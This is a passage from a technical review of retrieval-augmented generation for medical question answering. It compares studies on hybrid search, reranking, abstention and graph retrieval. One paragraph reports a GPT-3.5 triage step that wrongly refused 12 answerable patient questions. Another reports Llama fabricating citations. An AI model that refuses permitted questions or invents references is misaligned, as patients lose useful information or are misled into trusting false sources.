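With a = 0.4, the first passage scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38 and the second scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54. The passage about stopping warfarin ranks higher because it shares the words "warfarin" and "operation" with the question, although it doesn't mention painkillers. The useful passage comes first only when a is above two-thirds. But a question about an unusual drug may need a lower value, so that the exact name counts heavily. The builder should choose the value of a by testing several on real questions with known answers.

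Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem of different scales by using only each passage's position in the two lists. A passage receives 1 ÷ (k + position) from each list, and the system adds the two scores. Vollmer and colleagues set k to 60. With that setting, a passage that comes fifth in both lists scores 2/65, or 0.031. A passage that comes first by meaning and thirtieth by keyword scores lower, at 1/61 + 1/90, or 0.028. Lewis and colleagues used a version that also gives each search its own weight.

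A reranker can then reorder the top-ranked passages. Unlike an ordinary embedding model, it processes the question and a passage together, so it can account for how they relate. It is too slow to run on a whole collection, so Lewis and colleagues applied it to the top 15 passages. The table shows how often the correct passage ranked first or in the top ten for 7,901 test questions.

| Search method | First | In the first ten |
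|---|---|---|
| Keyword only | 48.2% | 88.7% |
| Best embedding model only | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| Both, combined by rank | 69.9% | 98.9% |
| Both, then reranked | 81.0% | 99.1% |

Combining the searches added little in this test, but the reranker made a large difference to the top result. For a system that puts ten passages in the prompt, combined search and reranking together found the right passage only 0.6 percentage points more often than the embedding model alone. They would matter more to a system that uses only one or two passages.

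These figures are probably better than a hospital would see. GPT-4.1-nano wrote each test question from the passage that the search then had to find, so the wording was likely to be similar and the answer was always in the collection. When a search failed, Lewis and colleagues found that the question was usually too vague, and real patients ask many vague questions.

A system can try to improve a poor question before searching. Li and Zhu had the model draft an answer and added the draft to the search, which raised accuracy on biomedical research questions from 51.6% to 56.9%. The extra step increased the average response time from 11.0 to 14.3 seconds. A draft that names the wrong drug could also lead the search to passages about that drug.

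### Writing the prompt

Including too few passages in the prompt may leave out a condition or an exception, while including too many adds irrelevant text that the model may misread. In the NICE system, Claude Sonnet 4's faithfulness was almost the same with five passages (0.989) as with ten (0.991). Each passage should include its title, section and date. Without them, a superseded guideline can look the same as a current one in the prompt, and the reader can't check the answer.

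Lewis and colleagues instructed the model to use only the supplied passages, to reproduce any relevant tables and to include links only if they appeared in the text. If nothing was relevant, it had to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found." All 70 of their evaluation questions had answers in the guidelines, so they didn't test how reliably the model gives this reply when a question can't be answered.

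A stricter design has the chatbot quote its sources without rewriting them. Lewis and colleagues describe an earlier system for University College London Hospitals that displayed only verbatim extracts. It found all the critical information and invented nothing, but its collection held only six short documents. Verbatim extracts can also be hard to read, especially when the answer is spread across several sections.

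As a safeguard, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 sort each question before the search into one of three groups: those the chatbot could answer, those it should answer with advice to consult a professional, and those it should decline. GPT-3.5 correctly declined all 26 questions that were out of scope or too risky. It also declined 12 of the 83 questions that the chatbot was meant to answer, including one about whether to take certain heart drugs with food. Each wrongful refusal would deny a patient useful information, so a builder should count these refusals as carefully as dangerous answers.

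### What the NICE scores measure

With retrieval, o4-mini's faithfulness on the 70 evaluation questions rose from 0.348 to 0.995, and GPT-4.1's rose from 0.596 to 0.993. Meditron3-8B, which had further training on medical literature and guidelines, scored 0.430 without retrieval.

However, o4-mini received no passages when it scored 0.348, so the judge could only compare its claims with guideline text it hadn't been given. True claims that the guideline omits would fail this comparison along with false ones, so the score doesn't mean that o4-mini invented 65% of what it wrote. The rise of 0.647 shows that retrieval keeps answers close to NICE's text, which makes them easier to verify, but the fall in false statements may be much smaller than this rise suggests.

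Lewis and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4 with web search restricted to NICE's site, which is a fairer comparison because the model could read the relevant guidance. It scored 0.883, compared with 0.589 for the model alone and 0.991 with the purpose-built retrieval system. Most of the improvement over the model alone came from access to the guidelines, and about a quarter came from the better search and prompt.

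Seven NHS clinicians graded the retrieval system's answers to the same questions. GPT-4.1 scored 98.7% for accuracy and o4-mini scored 96.6%, and no clinician marked any answer as completely wrong. On average, each clinician judged one of GPT-4.1's 70 answers and three of o4-mini's to be unsafe, mainly because they left out details, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening, rather than inventing content. A system can therefore give unsafe advice even with a faithfulness score of 0.995. The clinicians didn't grade any model without retrieval, so we can't tell from their marks how much retrieval contributed.

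### Comparing the same model with and without retrieval

Wada and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 11B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, with and without retrieval on 100 simulated consultations. A radiologist who didn't know which system wrote each answer found hallucinations in 8% of the answers without retrieval and in none with it. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, for example, the model alone recommended 5–10 mL of contrast medium in total. With retrieval, it recommended 22.5–30 mL, based on the child's weight.

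Zero hallucinations in 100 cases is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. The study counted errors that could change a patient's care as hallucinations, including a missing contraindication, so some of the eight may have been omissions. One radiologist made all these judgements. More importantly, three larger commercial models also had no hallucinations without retrieval, and the radiologist ranked all three above Llama with retrieval on average. On these cases, a better model removed the errors just as retrieval did. Retrieval was valuable mainly because it helped a small model that could keep patients' data inside the hospital.

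Vollmer and colleagues provide stronger evidence that retrieval can also help better models. They asked five models 50 questions about mouth cancer, with and without the guideline. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a reference answer and flagged contradictions and fabricated details.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination, alone | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% |
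| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% |

With retrieval, the average hallucination rate fell from 42% to 4%. On 25 further questions, it fell from 32% to 1%. Accuracy on a five-point scale rose by 0.64 points overall, but the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small and not statistically significant. Answers with retrieval were shorter, averaging 264 words compared with 484, but the reduction in hallucinations remained large after Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length.

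The exact size of the effect is still uncertain. The prompt asked every model to give recommendation grades where possible. A model without the guideline would have to remember the grade or guess, so the prompt probably encouraged some of the fabrications that retrieval then prevented. The judge's reference answers came from the German guideline, so it may have marked down advice that follows another country's practice.

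Human grading was also unstable. Three surgeons identified which answers used retrieval 98.5% of the time, even after the researchers had removed the citations, so their ratings weren't blind. In an earlier round, the surgeons had reported hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, compared with 7.3% for a GPT-5 chatbot that had the guideline. Their later ratings were much closer to the judge's. The paired comparison is a better design than the earlier round, and its result was consistent across all five models. Still, Mistral's hallucination rate without retrieval was 1.3% in one grading and 36% in another, so the baseline depends heavily on who grades the answers and how.

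### Pooled results

The average gain across many studies is smaller. Vollmer and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis that compared language models with and without retrieval on biomedical tasks and found a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). If a model alone answers 60% of questions correctly, its odds of a correct answer are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.35 gives odds of about 2.03, or 67% correct with retrieval.

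The outcome in that example is accuracy, but the meta-analysis pooled the overall effect of retrieval across different clinical tasks. It didn't measure invented content separately, so the figure can't be converted into a reduction in hallucinations. An average over such different tasks is also a poor guide to how a particular system will perform.

Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed research on hallucinations specifically. They found 44 studies published up to April 2025, 18 of which examined retrieval, and report that hallucinations fell by 30–50%. They didn't pool the results because the studies measured different outcomes in different ways. They rated only 11 of the 44 studies as high quality, and seven were themselves systematic reviews, so some evidence may have been counted twice. The range is best read as a rough summary of reported results.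 By comparison, the fall from 42% to 4% in the mouth cancer study is a reduction of about 90%.

### A collection that contains the answer

The most successful systems searched small, curated collections that contained the answers to their test questions. Vollmer and colleagues wrote their questions from the guideline that the models then searched. Each NICE question needed only one guideline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped draft both the contrast media collection and the test cases, and radiologists checked both against professional guidance. When Vollmer and colleagues gave DeepSeek the correct section without any search, its hallucination rate was zero. Plain retrieval seems to work very well when the collection contains the right text and the model receives it.

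In *MEGA-RAG*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B on 890 public health questions with yes-or-no answers. They filled the collection with passages on related topics that didn't contain the answers, to avoid giving them away.

| System | Wrongly answered "yes" | Wrongly answered "no" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 224 | 72 | 66.7% |
| Plain retrieval | 121 | 210 | 62.8% |
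| MEGA-RAG | 114 | 71 | 79.1% |

Plain retrieval nearly halved false "yes" answers but almost tripled false "no" answers, raising the total number of errors from 296 to 331. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to a search that excluded too many borderline passages. The design of the collection suggests another explanation: the model may answer "no" when its passages contain no support for a claim. A false "no" could lead a patient to miss out on a vaccine or treatment that works.

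The paper's headline claim that hallucinations fell by more than 40% is about MEGA-RAG, not plain retrieval. MEGA-RAG adds a knowledge graph, generates several answers, compares them and searches again if they disagree. By the counts in the table, it made 38% fewer errors than the model alone and 44% fewer than plain retrieval. These are errors in yes-or-no decisions, so they don't measure how many false statements the accompanying explanations contained.

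The heart failure study doesn't show how much retrieval helps, because it had no comparison without retrieval and didn't measure hallucinations. The chatbot's search results were good, but the quality of its answers is uncertain. A second check by GPT-3.5 shortened the replies to closer to the length of the reference answers, but they then contained fewer words from those answers. No clinician examined whether the lost words included anything important.

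Even an authoritative source doesn't guarantee an improvement. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on antibiotics for preventing heart infections in which retrieval made two of three models less accurate. Before building anything, a team can at least check whether its collection fits its users. It can gather 100 real questions, without looking at the documents first, and ask a clinician to mark those that the collection fully answers. If the clinician marks 70, a chatbot that keeps strictly to its passages can fully answer at most those 70, and the team needs to test separately what it does with the other 30.

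## Why retrieved passages can leave answers no better or make them worse

Plain retrieval helps only if the right text reaches the model, and for many medical questions that doesn't happen. The search may return only irrelevant pages, which then fill the prompt. Even when the search succeeds, the model may overlook the best passage, rely on a worse one, or get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without any passages.

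Most studies compare only the final answers, so they can't show which of these things went wrong. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) checked every stage in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They put 200 questions to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieval. Half were patients' questions from *K-QA*. The other half resembled questions from the US medical licensing exam, which describe a case at length and ask for a diagnosis or a decision. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the retrieved passages, the models' use of them and the 800 answers.

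The retrieval system followed common practice and was not tuned for these questions. Its retriever, MedCPT, fetched 16 passages per question from PubMed (a database of millions of research papers), Wikipedia, medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls (a reference work for doctors).

### The search finds nothing relevant

The experts counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one must-have point, even partly. Only 22% of the passages met this fairly generous standard.

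| | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the 16 | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have points that the passages support | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The model had to supply two-thirds of the essential content from its weights, as it would without retrieval. Kim and colleagues suggest that results were worse on exam-style questions because their long case histories contain many details that can lead the search to irrelevant passages.

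The NICE system in the previous section put the right passage among its top ten 99% of the time, but it searched 300 guidelines with questions written from those guidelines. Searching a vast general collection is a different problem, because most of PubMed's many papers on ibuprofen report the results of one experiment, and few include advice on what a patient should take.

A broad collection also makes ambiguous words more likely to cause errors. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama then described the character. A builder could have prevented this error by leaving Wikipedia out of the collection.

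### The model overlooks good passages and uses bad ones

GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages that the search found, and Llama cited 28%. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. GPT-4o averaged 2.6 irrelevant and 1.8 relevant ones per question.

Llama also added its own references. About 38% of its citations matched none of the retrieved passages, and the researchers couldn't find 77% of these online. Many had made-up titles or authors. A patient who saw these references could reasonably but mistakenly trust the answer more.

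Kim and colleagues tested how these failures affected the answers by grouping the must-have points according to what had happened to the supporting passage. They then compared how often each model included the points with and without retrieval.

| Must-have points | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama alone | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage found and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
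| Passage found but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| No supporting passage found | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when it returned the right passage and the model used it. It did harm in the other two rows, and the bottom row alone contains two-thirds of the points. Llama left out points that it had included when it had no passages. The top row may slightly overstate the benefit of retrieval, since a model that cites a passage is likely to have stated the point.

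Statements that cited irrelevant passages were also more often false, at least for Llama, the smaller model. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were true, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. The passages may not explain the whole gap, because questions for which the search finds no relevant passage may also be harder to answer.

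Overall, the share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62% with retrieval, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of individual statements that were true fell by less than two percentage points for both models. The share of must-have points covered fell by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama.

These changes are small. A fall from 68% to 62% is 12 answers out of 200, and pairs of experts agreed only moderately on which statements were true (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51). The study gives good reason to doubt that standard retrieval improved these answers, but weaker evidence that it made GPT-4o less accurate.

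### A passage overrides a correct answer

Some of the errors came from passages that were true but didn't apply. GPT-4o without retrieval correctly said that a level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin was normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that didn't fit the case in the question.

Another patient asked for the safest amount of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, to take at one time. GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg. Several of the retrieved studies had used 400 mg as a standard single dose, but their purpose wasn't to find the safest dose. When someone asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models answered without retrieval by describing how long a person stays ill. Given passages about past epidemics, they described the length of the flu season instead.

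A faithfulness check might well pass the prolactin answer, because a passage does contain the number 25. Nor can the model always favour what it learned in training, because the passage should take precedence when that knowledge is out of date. The model needs to identify which patients the passage describes, but a short extract may not include that information. Storing the relevant patient group with each reference range or dose would help.

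### Passages make the model less willing to abstain

A model that finds no answer in its passages should say so, unless it reliably knows the answer already. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied how often models do this. It defines passages as sufficient if someone could draw a definite, plausible answer from them, which is a stricter test than relevance. Five passages could all discuss warfarin, surgery and painkillers without settling whether the patient may take ibuprofen. Sufficient passages can still be wrong. The old leaflet on paracetamol would count as sufficient because it gives a clear answer about the dose.

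The models abstained less when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o's barely changed (34% to 31%). Part of the fall is welcome, since some passages supplied the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text on the subject makes a model more confident. The questions tested general knowledge and the models date from 2024, so the rates won't apply to a medical chatbot today, though the same effect is worth testing for.

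Refusing to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the models got 35–62% of such questions right, some from their weights and some by combining partial clues. *RAG-X* found the same kind of ungrounded but correct answer in medicine. Joren and colleagues instead combined a second model's judgement of whether the passages were sufficient with the answering model's estimate of how likely it was to be right. The system abstained if the combined score fell below a threshold. Among the questions it answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10%. A hospital could set a high threshold and accept more refusals.

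Training models to abstain was less successful. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples where the correct response was "I don't know", but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### Filtering passages and rewriting the question

Kim and colleagues tried two fixes. The first filtered out irrelevant passages before the model read them. Models that had not been trained for this task filtered poorly, and GPT-4o kept only 32% of the relevant passages. Llama-3.1-8B did better after training on the experts' judgements, keeping 66% of the relevant passages, but only 59% of what it kept was relevant.

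The second fix was to rewrite the question before searching. The model drafts an answer, and the system uses that draft as the search query. On one set of exam questions, this raised the share of passages that the filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%.

The table shows Llama's accuracy on five multiple-choice exams, using 32 passages per question.

| Exam | Model alone | Plain retrieval | With both repairs |
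|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU (medical) | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

The paper highlights gains of 12 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA over the model alone. Plain retrieval produced about nine of the 12 points on MedMCQA, so the repairs added only about three. The repairs helped much more on MedQA, where plain retrieval had lowered the model's score. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but nothing on the other three exams, where it already scored 86–93% alone. None of these figures measures invented content.

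Rewriting the question can misdirect the search if the draft is wrong. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a standard form of rewriting on three small models in *Ruling Out to Rule In*. Compared with searching for the original question, rewriting raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy from 38.2% to 47.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 53.0% to 48.1% and Gemma-2-9B's from 60.9% to 54.7%.

Their alternative imitates the way a doctor rules out similar conditions. A model writes one description of the likely answer and another of the most plausible wrong answer, and the system scores each passage by both:

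score = similarity to the likely answer − λ × similarity to the plausible wrong answer

The system multiplies a passage's score for the second condition by λ and subtracts the result from its score for the first. With λ = 1, a passage that scores 0.7 and 0.6 gets 0.1, while a passage that scores 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.4 and ranks higher. If the two conditions are so alike that the subtraction removes useful text about the first, the system reduces λ. Even with λ fixed at 1, average accuracy rose to 55.0% for Llama, 61.4% for Qwen and 68.1% for Gemma.

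A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the descriptions after seeing the answer options. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's ability to answer the questions, because its choice of passages can reveal the answer. The main comparison also doesn't test any model without retrieval, so it shows that the method improves a poor search, but a small model might have done as well with no search.

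### Small gains across ten datasets

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing a better search method or collection avoids these problems. The study ran five open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on ten sets of medical questions. It compared four search methods and four collections: PubMed abstracts, textbooks, doctors' replies from the website HealthCareMagic, and posts from the public forum Yahoo Answers.

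On the seven open-ended sets, retrieval raised the average ROUGE-L score by at most 1.18 points out of 100. The choice of search method and collection made little difference. But ROUGE-L measures only word overlap, so we can't tell from it whether the models hallucinated less.

The exception was BioASQ, whose questions experts wrote from PubMed papers. Searching PubMed raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on it from 21.65 to 27.43, while searching the other three collections had almost no effect or lowered the score slightly. There were only 80 BioASQ questions, but all five models improved most with PubMed.

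Retrieval usually lowered scores on the three multiple-choice exams in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' study. Averaged over the exams, 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection scored below the same model without retrieval, 12 of them by more than two points. Mistral-7B fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe the effects of retrieval as typically within one or two points, which understates the losses on these exams.

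These losses may be overstated, because the scores without retrieval look too high. Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.8% on MedQA and 80.8% on MedMCQA, compared with 67.2% and 52.8% in the Yale study. According to the paper, the model received only the question, and the published prompt contains no worked example. Yet in a separate test of worked examples, the same model scored 82.9% with one example, almost identical to its average of 82.8% without retrieval. The runs without retrieval may also have included an example, which would have given them an unfair advantage, but the match could equally be a coincidence.

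Llama-3.1-70B scored 81.1% on MedQA when given passages from textbooks and 91.7% when given passages from Yahoo Answers. Forum posts are unlikely to help that much more than textbooks on a medical licensing exam. Something other than medical content, such as how the scoring program read the answers, may have affected these scores.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues blame the models' weak use of evidence more than the search. They can't establish this from their main experiments, which didn't include a measure of whether the passages were relevant. Their smaller test is more convincing. They selected 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which a model judge found that the passages contained the answer, then added 20 unrelated documents. The table gives the results for keyword search (BM25).

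| Model | Alone | With sufficient passages | With 20 unrelated documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

Both Llama models improved a great deal with good passages, while both Qwen models got slightly worse, so a model's size doesn't predict how well it uses evidence. With the twenty unrelated documents, every model scored lower than it did without retrieval. Twenty is a lot of irrelevant documents, but 12 or 13 of the 16 passages in the Yale study were also irrelevant. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but the falls of 20 points or more are too large to dismiss.

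### Searching in several steps

A system can search repeatedly if a single search often misses relevant passages. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 25 models on 104 multiple-choice radiology questions. The system extracts the main clinical concepts from a question and researches each answer option separately on Radiopaedia, a reference website for radiologists. It revises searches that fail, then compiles the evidence for and against each option into a report, which the answering model reads before choosing an answer.

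Average accuracy was 67% without retrieval, 69% with a single search and 75% with the multi-step system. A radiologist judged the retrieved material relevant for only 48 of the 104 questions, under a strict rule that allowed no incorrect or off-topic content. Accuracy rose from 68% to 81% on those 48 questions and, as calculated from these figures, from about 66% to 70% on the other 56. Most of the benefit therefore came from questions whose retrieved material met the rule, but material that fell short of it did not reduce accuracy on average.

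Wind and colleagues' measure of hallucination can't support their claim that their system reduced it. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the system retrieved relevant material, so a model without retrieval can't hallucinate by their definition. They report hallucinations on about 9% of all questions, but only the 48 questions with relevant retrieved material could count. The models got about a fifth of those wrong.

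The largest models gained little. GPT-5 rose from 82% to 88% and o3 from 86% to 88%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 82% to 80%. As a group, these models showed no statistically significant improvement. Smaller models gained more, but some of the gain may come from the reasoning of two other models, Mistral Large and GPT-4o-mini, which helped prepare the reports, as well as from the Radiopaedia text.

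The reports did contain useful information, since the radiologist answered 68% of the questions correctly with them and 51% without. However, the average time per question rose from 54 seconds to 324. The method also needs a list of possible answers to research, which a patient's question doesn't provide.

### Twenty-eight questions about preventing a heart infection

Some dental procedures can let bacteria into the blood and cause infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart, so dentists give antibiotics to patients at high risk. Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, tested models on 28 true-or-false questions about the 2021 American guideline, using that guideline as the source of retrieved passages. Yuan and colleagues cite this study as showing that retrieval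 made two of three models less accurate.

The original result is less clear. GPT-4o scored 78.6% both with and without retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with retrieval, but neither drop was statistically significant. When the prompt began "You are an experienced dentist", Gemini's score rose with retrieval and only Claude's fell, again not significantly. The scores without retrieval came from the team's earlier study, so the models may have changed between the two studies.

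Retrieval did not improve the answers even though this collection contained all the information needed. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned the guideline, and that its most important content is in tables, which are hard to search. Their system split the guideline's text into pieces of about 1,000 characters, which could easily separate a drug from its dose.

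The scoring may also have contributed. The researchers marked refusals and uncertain answers as wrong, which rewards guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 42.1% with retrieval, worse than tossing a coin, as one would expect if it often refused to answer. The paper doesn't report refusals separately, so this explanation is a guess.

In a letter to the journal, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) add that accuracy counts all errors equally. Withholding antibiotics from someone with an artificial heart valve could be fatal, whereas giving an unnecessary dose usually does much less harm. Two systems with the same score could therefore differ greatly in safety. They also note that the same role prompt affected different models differently, so a result applies to the whole system tested (model, prompt and search settings), not to retrieval in general.

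### Current models and current rules

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, but *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models between July and October 2026, including several of the strongest then available. Its 142 questions cover Australian rules on subsidised medicines, doctors' billing, professional obligations, vaccination and screening, and urgent symptoms. A model's training is least likely to be enough for questions like these, because the rules are local and change often.

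Without any source, the models' accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 83.9%. Few answers were "I don't know", and depending on the model, 7% to 48% of answers were wrong and carried no warning.

Epstein then repeated most of the questions with the exact text of the rule in the prompt. Across all the models, 684 wrong answers became right, 81 stayed wrong, and 26 right answers became wrong. The correct text thus fixed about nine in ten wrong answers and made roughly one in a hundred right answers wrong. Today's models seem to be much better at using a short, correct passage than results from older models suggest.

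A real search has to find that passage first. In July, Epstein gave ten of the models live web search, and all ten improved. Their scores ranged from 52% to 82% without search and from 84% to 95% with it. The rules are on public websites, so they are fairly easy to find, unlike a private hospital protocol. Still, this is direct evidence that search can help recent models with medical questions whose answers they don't reliably know.

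One general practitioner wrote all the questions and reference answers, and nobody has independently reviewed the answers. Epstein has already corrected one that relied on an old guideline. The scoring covers single facts, so it can't show whether a model invented anything in a longer explanation. Search may also fail to help when the correct answer is that no rule exists. On five vaccination questions where the guideline gives no instruction, 82% of the models' answers gave one.

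### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes down to how many errors retrieval repairs and how many it introduces. Suppose a model alone answers a share a of questions correctly. Retrieval corrects a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × s

If retrieval corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 9 points (12 − 3), and a model that starts at 95% loses about 3 points (1.5 − 4.75). Retrieval breaks even at a starting accuracy of r ÷ (r + s), where r is the share of wrong answers it corrects and s is the share of right answers it spoils. In this example, that is about 86%. With Epstein's figures, roughly r = 0.89 and s = 0.01, retrieval would help any model that scored below about 99% without it.

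The fit between the collection and the questions largely determines r and s. In the successful studies of mouth cancer and contrast media, the collection was small and contained the answers. At Yale, the passages supported a third of the points the answers needed to make. The radiology system gained 13 points where the evidence was clean and about 4 elsewhere. The endocarditis study shows that having the right document isn't enough if splitting it into passages or searching them loses the relevant part.

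How often a model is right without retrieval depends on how strong it is on the particular questions asked. GPT-4o scored above 90% on two of the Yale group's exams, so retrieval had few wrong answers to correct and could have spoiled many right ones. GPT-5, a newer model, still invented content in 28% of its answers about a German guideline on mouth cancer, and leading models in 2026 still get some Australian rules wrong. Before adding retrieval, a builder should measure how often the chosen model already answers the actual questions correctly, because public exam scores are a poor substitute for that measurement.

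Whether retrieval appears to help can also depend on what a study measures. In the mouth cancer study, GPT-5 hallucinated much less with retrieval, but the gain in its accuracy rating was not statistically significant. A researcher who had recorded only accuracy would have concluded that retrieval did nothing for GPT-5. Exam scores can also miss a reduction in hallucination. The Yale experts did check free text for false statements, so their result is the most direct evidence here that standard retrieval from a general collection may fail to reduce hallucination.

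## How to build graph retrieval, and what it adds to plain retrieval

Plain retrieval can miss a necessary fact that is worded differently from the question or is in another document. Graph retrieval can reach such a fact by following relations, but it takes much more preparation because the builder must first turn the documents into a graph.

### Turning documents into a graph

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the whole process in *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*. They collected 142 publications on ready-made traditional remedies for children with flu and split them into 1,294 short passages. They also listed the permitted entity types, such as symptoms and medicines, and the relations allowed between them. A language model then extracted entities and relations from each passage, with instructions to record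 only what the text stated and leave out anything unclear. The researchers checked its output against the original text.

The next step is to merge synonyms. If "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" (the American name for the same drug) remain separate entities, a search that starts from one will miss the facts attached to the other. Li and colleagues matched such variants to standard medical terms. When two publications gave different doses, Li and colleagues kept both doses and the source of each. Their graph had 3,211 entities and other nodes, joined by 19,671 relations.

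Each fact in the graph should also keep a link to the text it came from. A clinician can then check the fact against its source, and the system can put the original wording in the prompt, including conditions that a basic relation leaves out, such as "unless a doctor has agreed".

A builder can also extract facts with fixed rules instead of a language model. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, did this at the Mayo Clinic with advice for patients recovering from plastic surgery. Their graph allows eight types of entity and five relations: "expected after", "requires escalation to", "managed with", "contraindicated with" and "related to". A short list of relations keeps a graph simple, but it can't express some facts precisely. None of the five means "is a kind of", so "ibuprofen is an NSAID"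 would have to become "ibuprofen is related to NSAIDs", which is less informative.

### Following relations from the question

In the warfarin example, the system matches the drug names in the patient's question to entities in the graph, and two steps connect them:

ibuprofen → is a → NSAID → raises the risk of bleeding with → warfarin

Suppose one passage describes ibuprofen as an NSAID for pain and fever, another warns people on warfarin about NSAIDs, and no passage mentions both drugs. Plain retrieval might return only the first passage, or neither if passages about stopping warfarin before surgery fill the prompt.

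The graph helps less if the model can already identify ibuprofen as an NSAID, as most can, because retrieval then has to supply only the warning. A graph should help more with a new or obscure drug whose class the model can't identify.

A common entity such as "surgery" may have hundreds of relations, so the system has to rank them. Prabha and colleagues give facts one step from the question a base score of 1.00 and facts two steps away 0.65. They add points for clinical importance and for words shared with the question, then keep the 16 highest-scoring facts. They stop at two steps because longer paths tend to bring in facts barely related to the question.

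Many systems store the graph in a database and search it with a query language. A language model can write the query, but an invalid query returns nothing. In *Graph retrieval augmented large language models* (2025), Song, Xu and colleagues tested this with eight models on rare genetic diseases. Gemini-pro rarely wrote a valid query, and its accuracy on open-ended cases from published papers fell from 25.2% without the graph to 1.2% with it. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by writing the queries in advance, one for each kind of question (doses, contraindications and so on), so that the system only has to fill in the names. However, such a system can't search for anything its builders didn't foresee.

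### When no entity matches

Prabha and colleagues give "can I have a glass of wine?" as an example of a question on which graph retrieval can fail. Suppose the graph contains a warning about alcohol and painkillers. The question mentions neither, so if "wine" isn't in the graph, the search has no node to start from and misses the warning. Plain retrieval would probably find it, because "wine" and "alcohol" have similar embeddings.

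The Mayo Clinic system failed this way in testing. "Can I have a bath?" didn't match an entity called "shower restrictions", and "my scar is itchy" didn't match "wound pruritus", the medical term for the same complaint.

Adding everyday synonyms helps, but nobody can list every phrase a patient might use. Another remedy is to compare embeddings and start from the nearest entities. Song and colleagues also tested this, and Gemini-pro's accuracy rose to 86.0% on the cases where its own queries had failed. However, looser matching can confuse similar entities. Song and colleagues point out that an exact query separates the genes ARID1A and ARID1B, but their embeddings are very close. This can reveal a useful connection, but it could also attach one gene's diseases to the other. Drugs with similar names could be confused in the same way.

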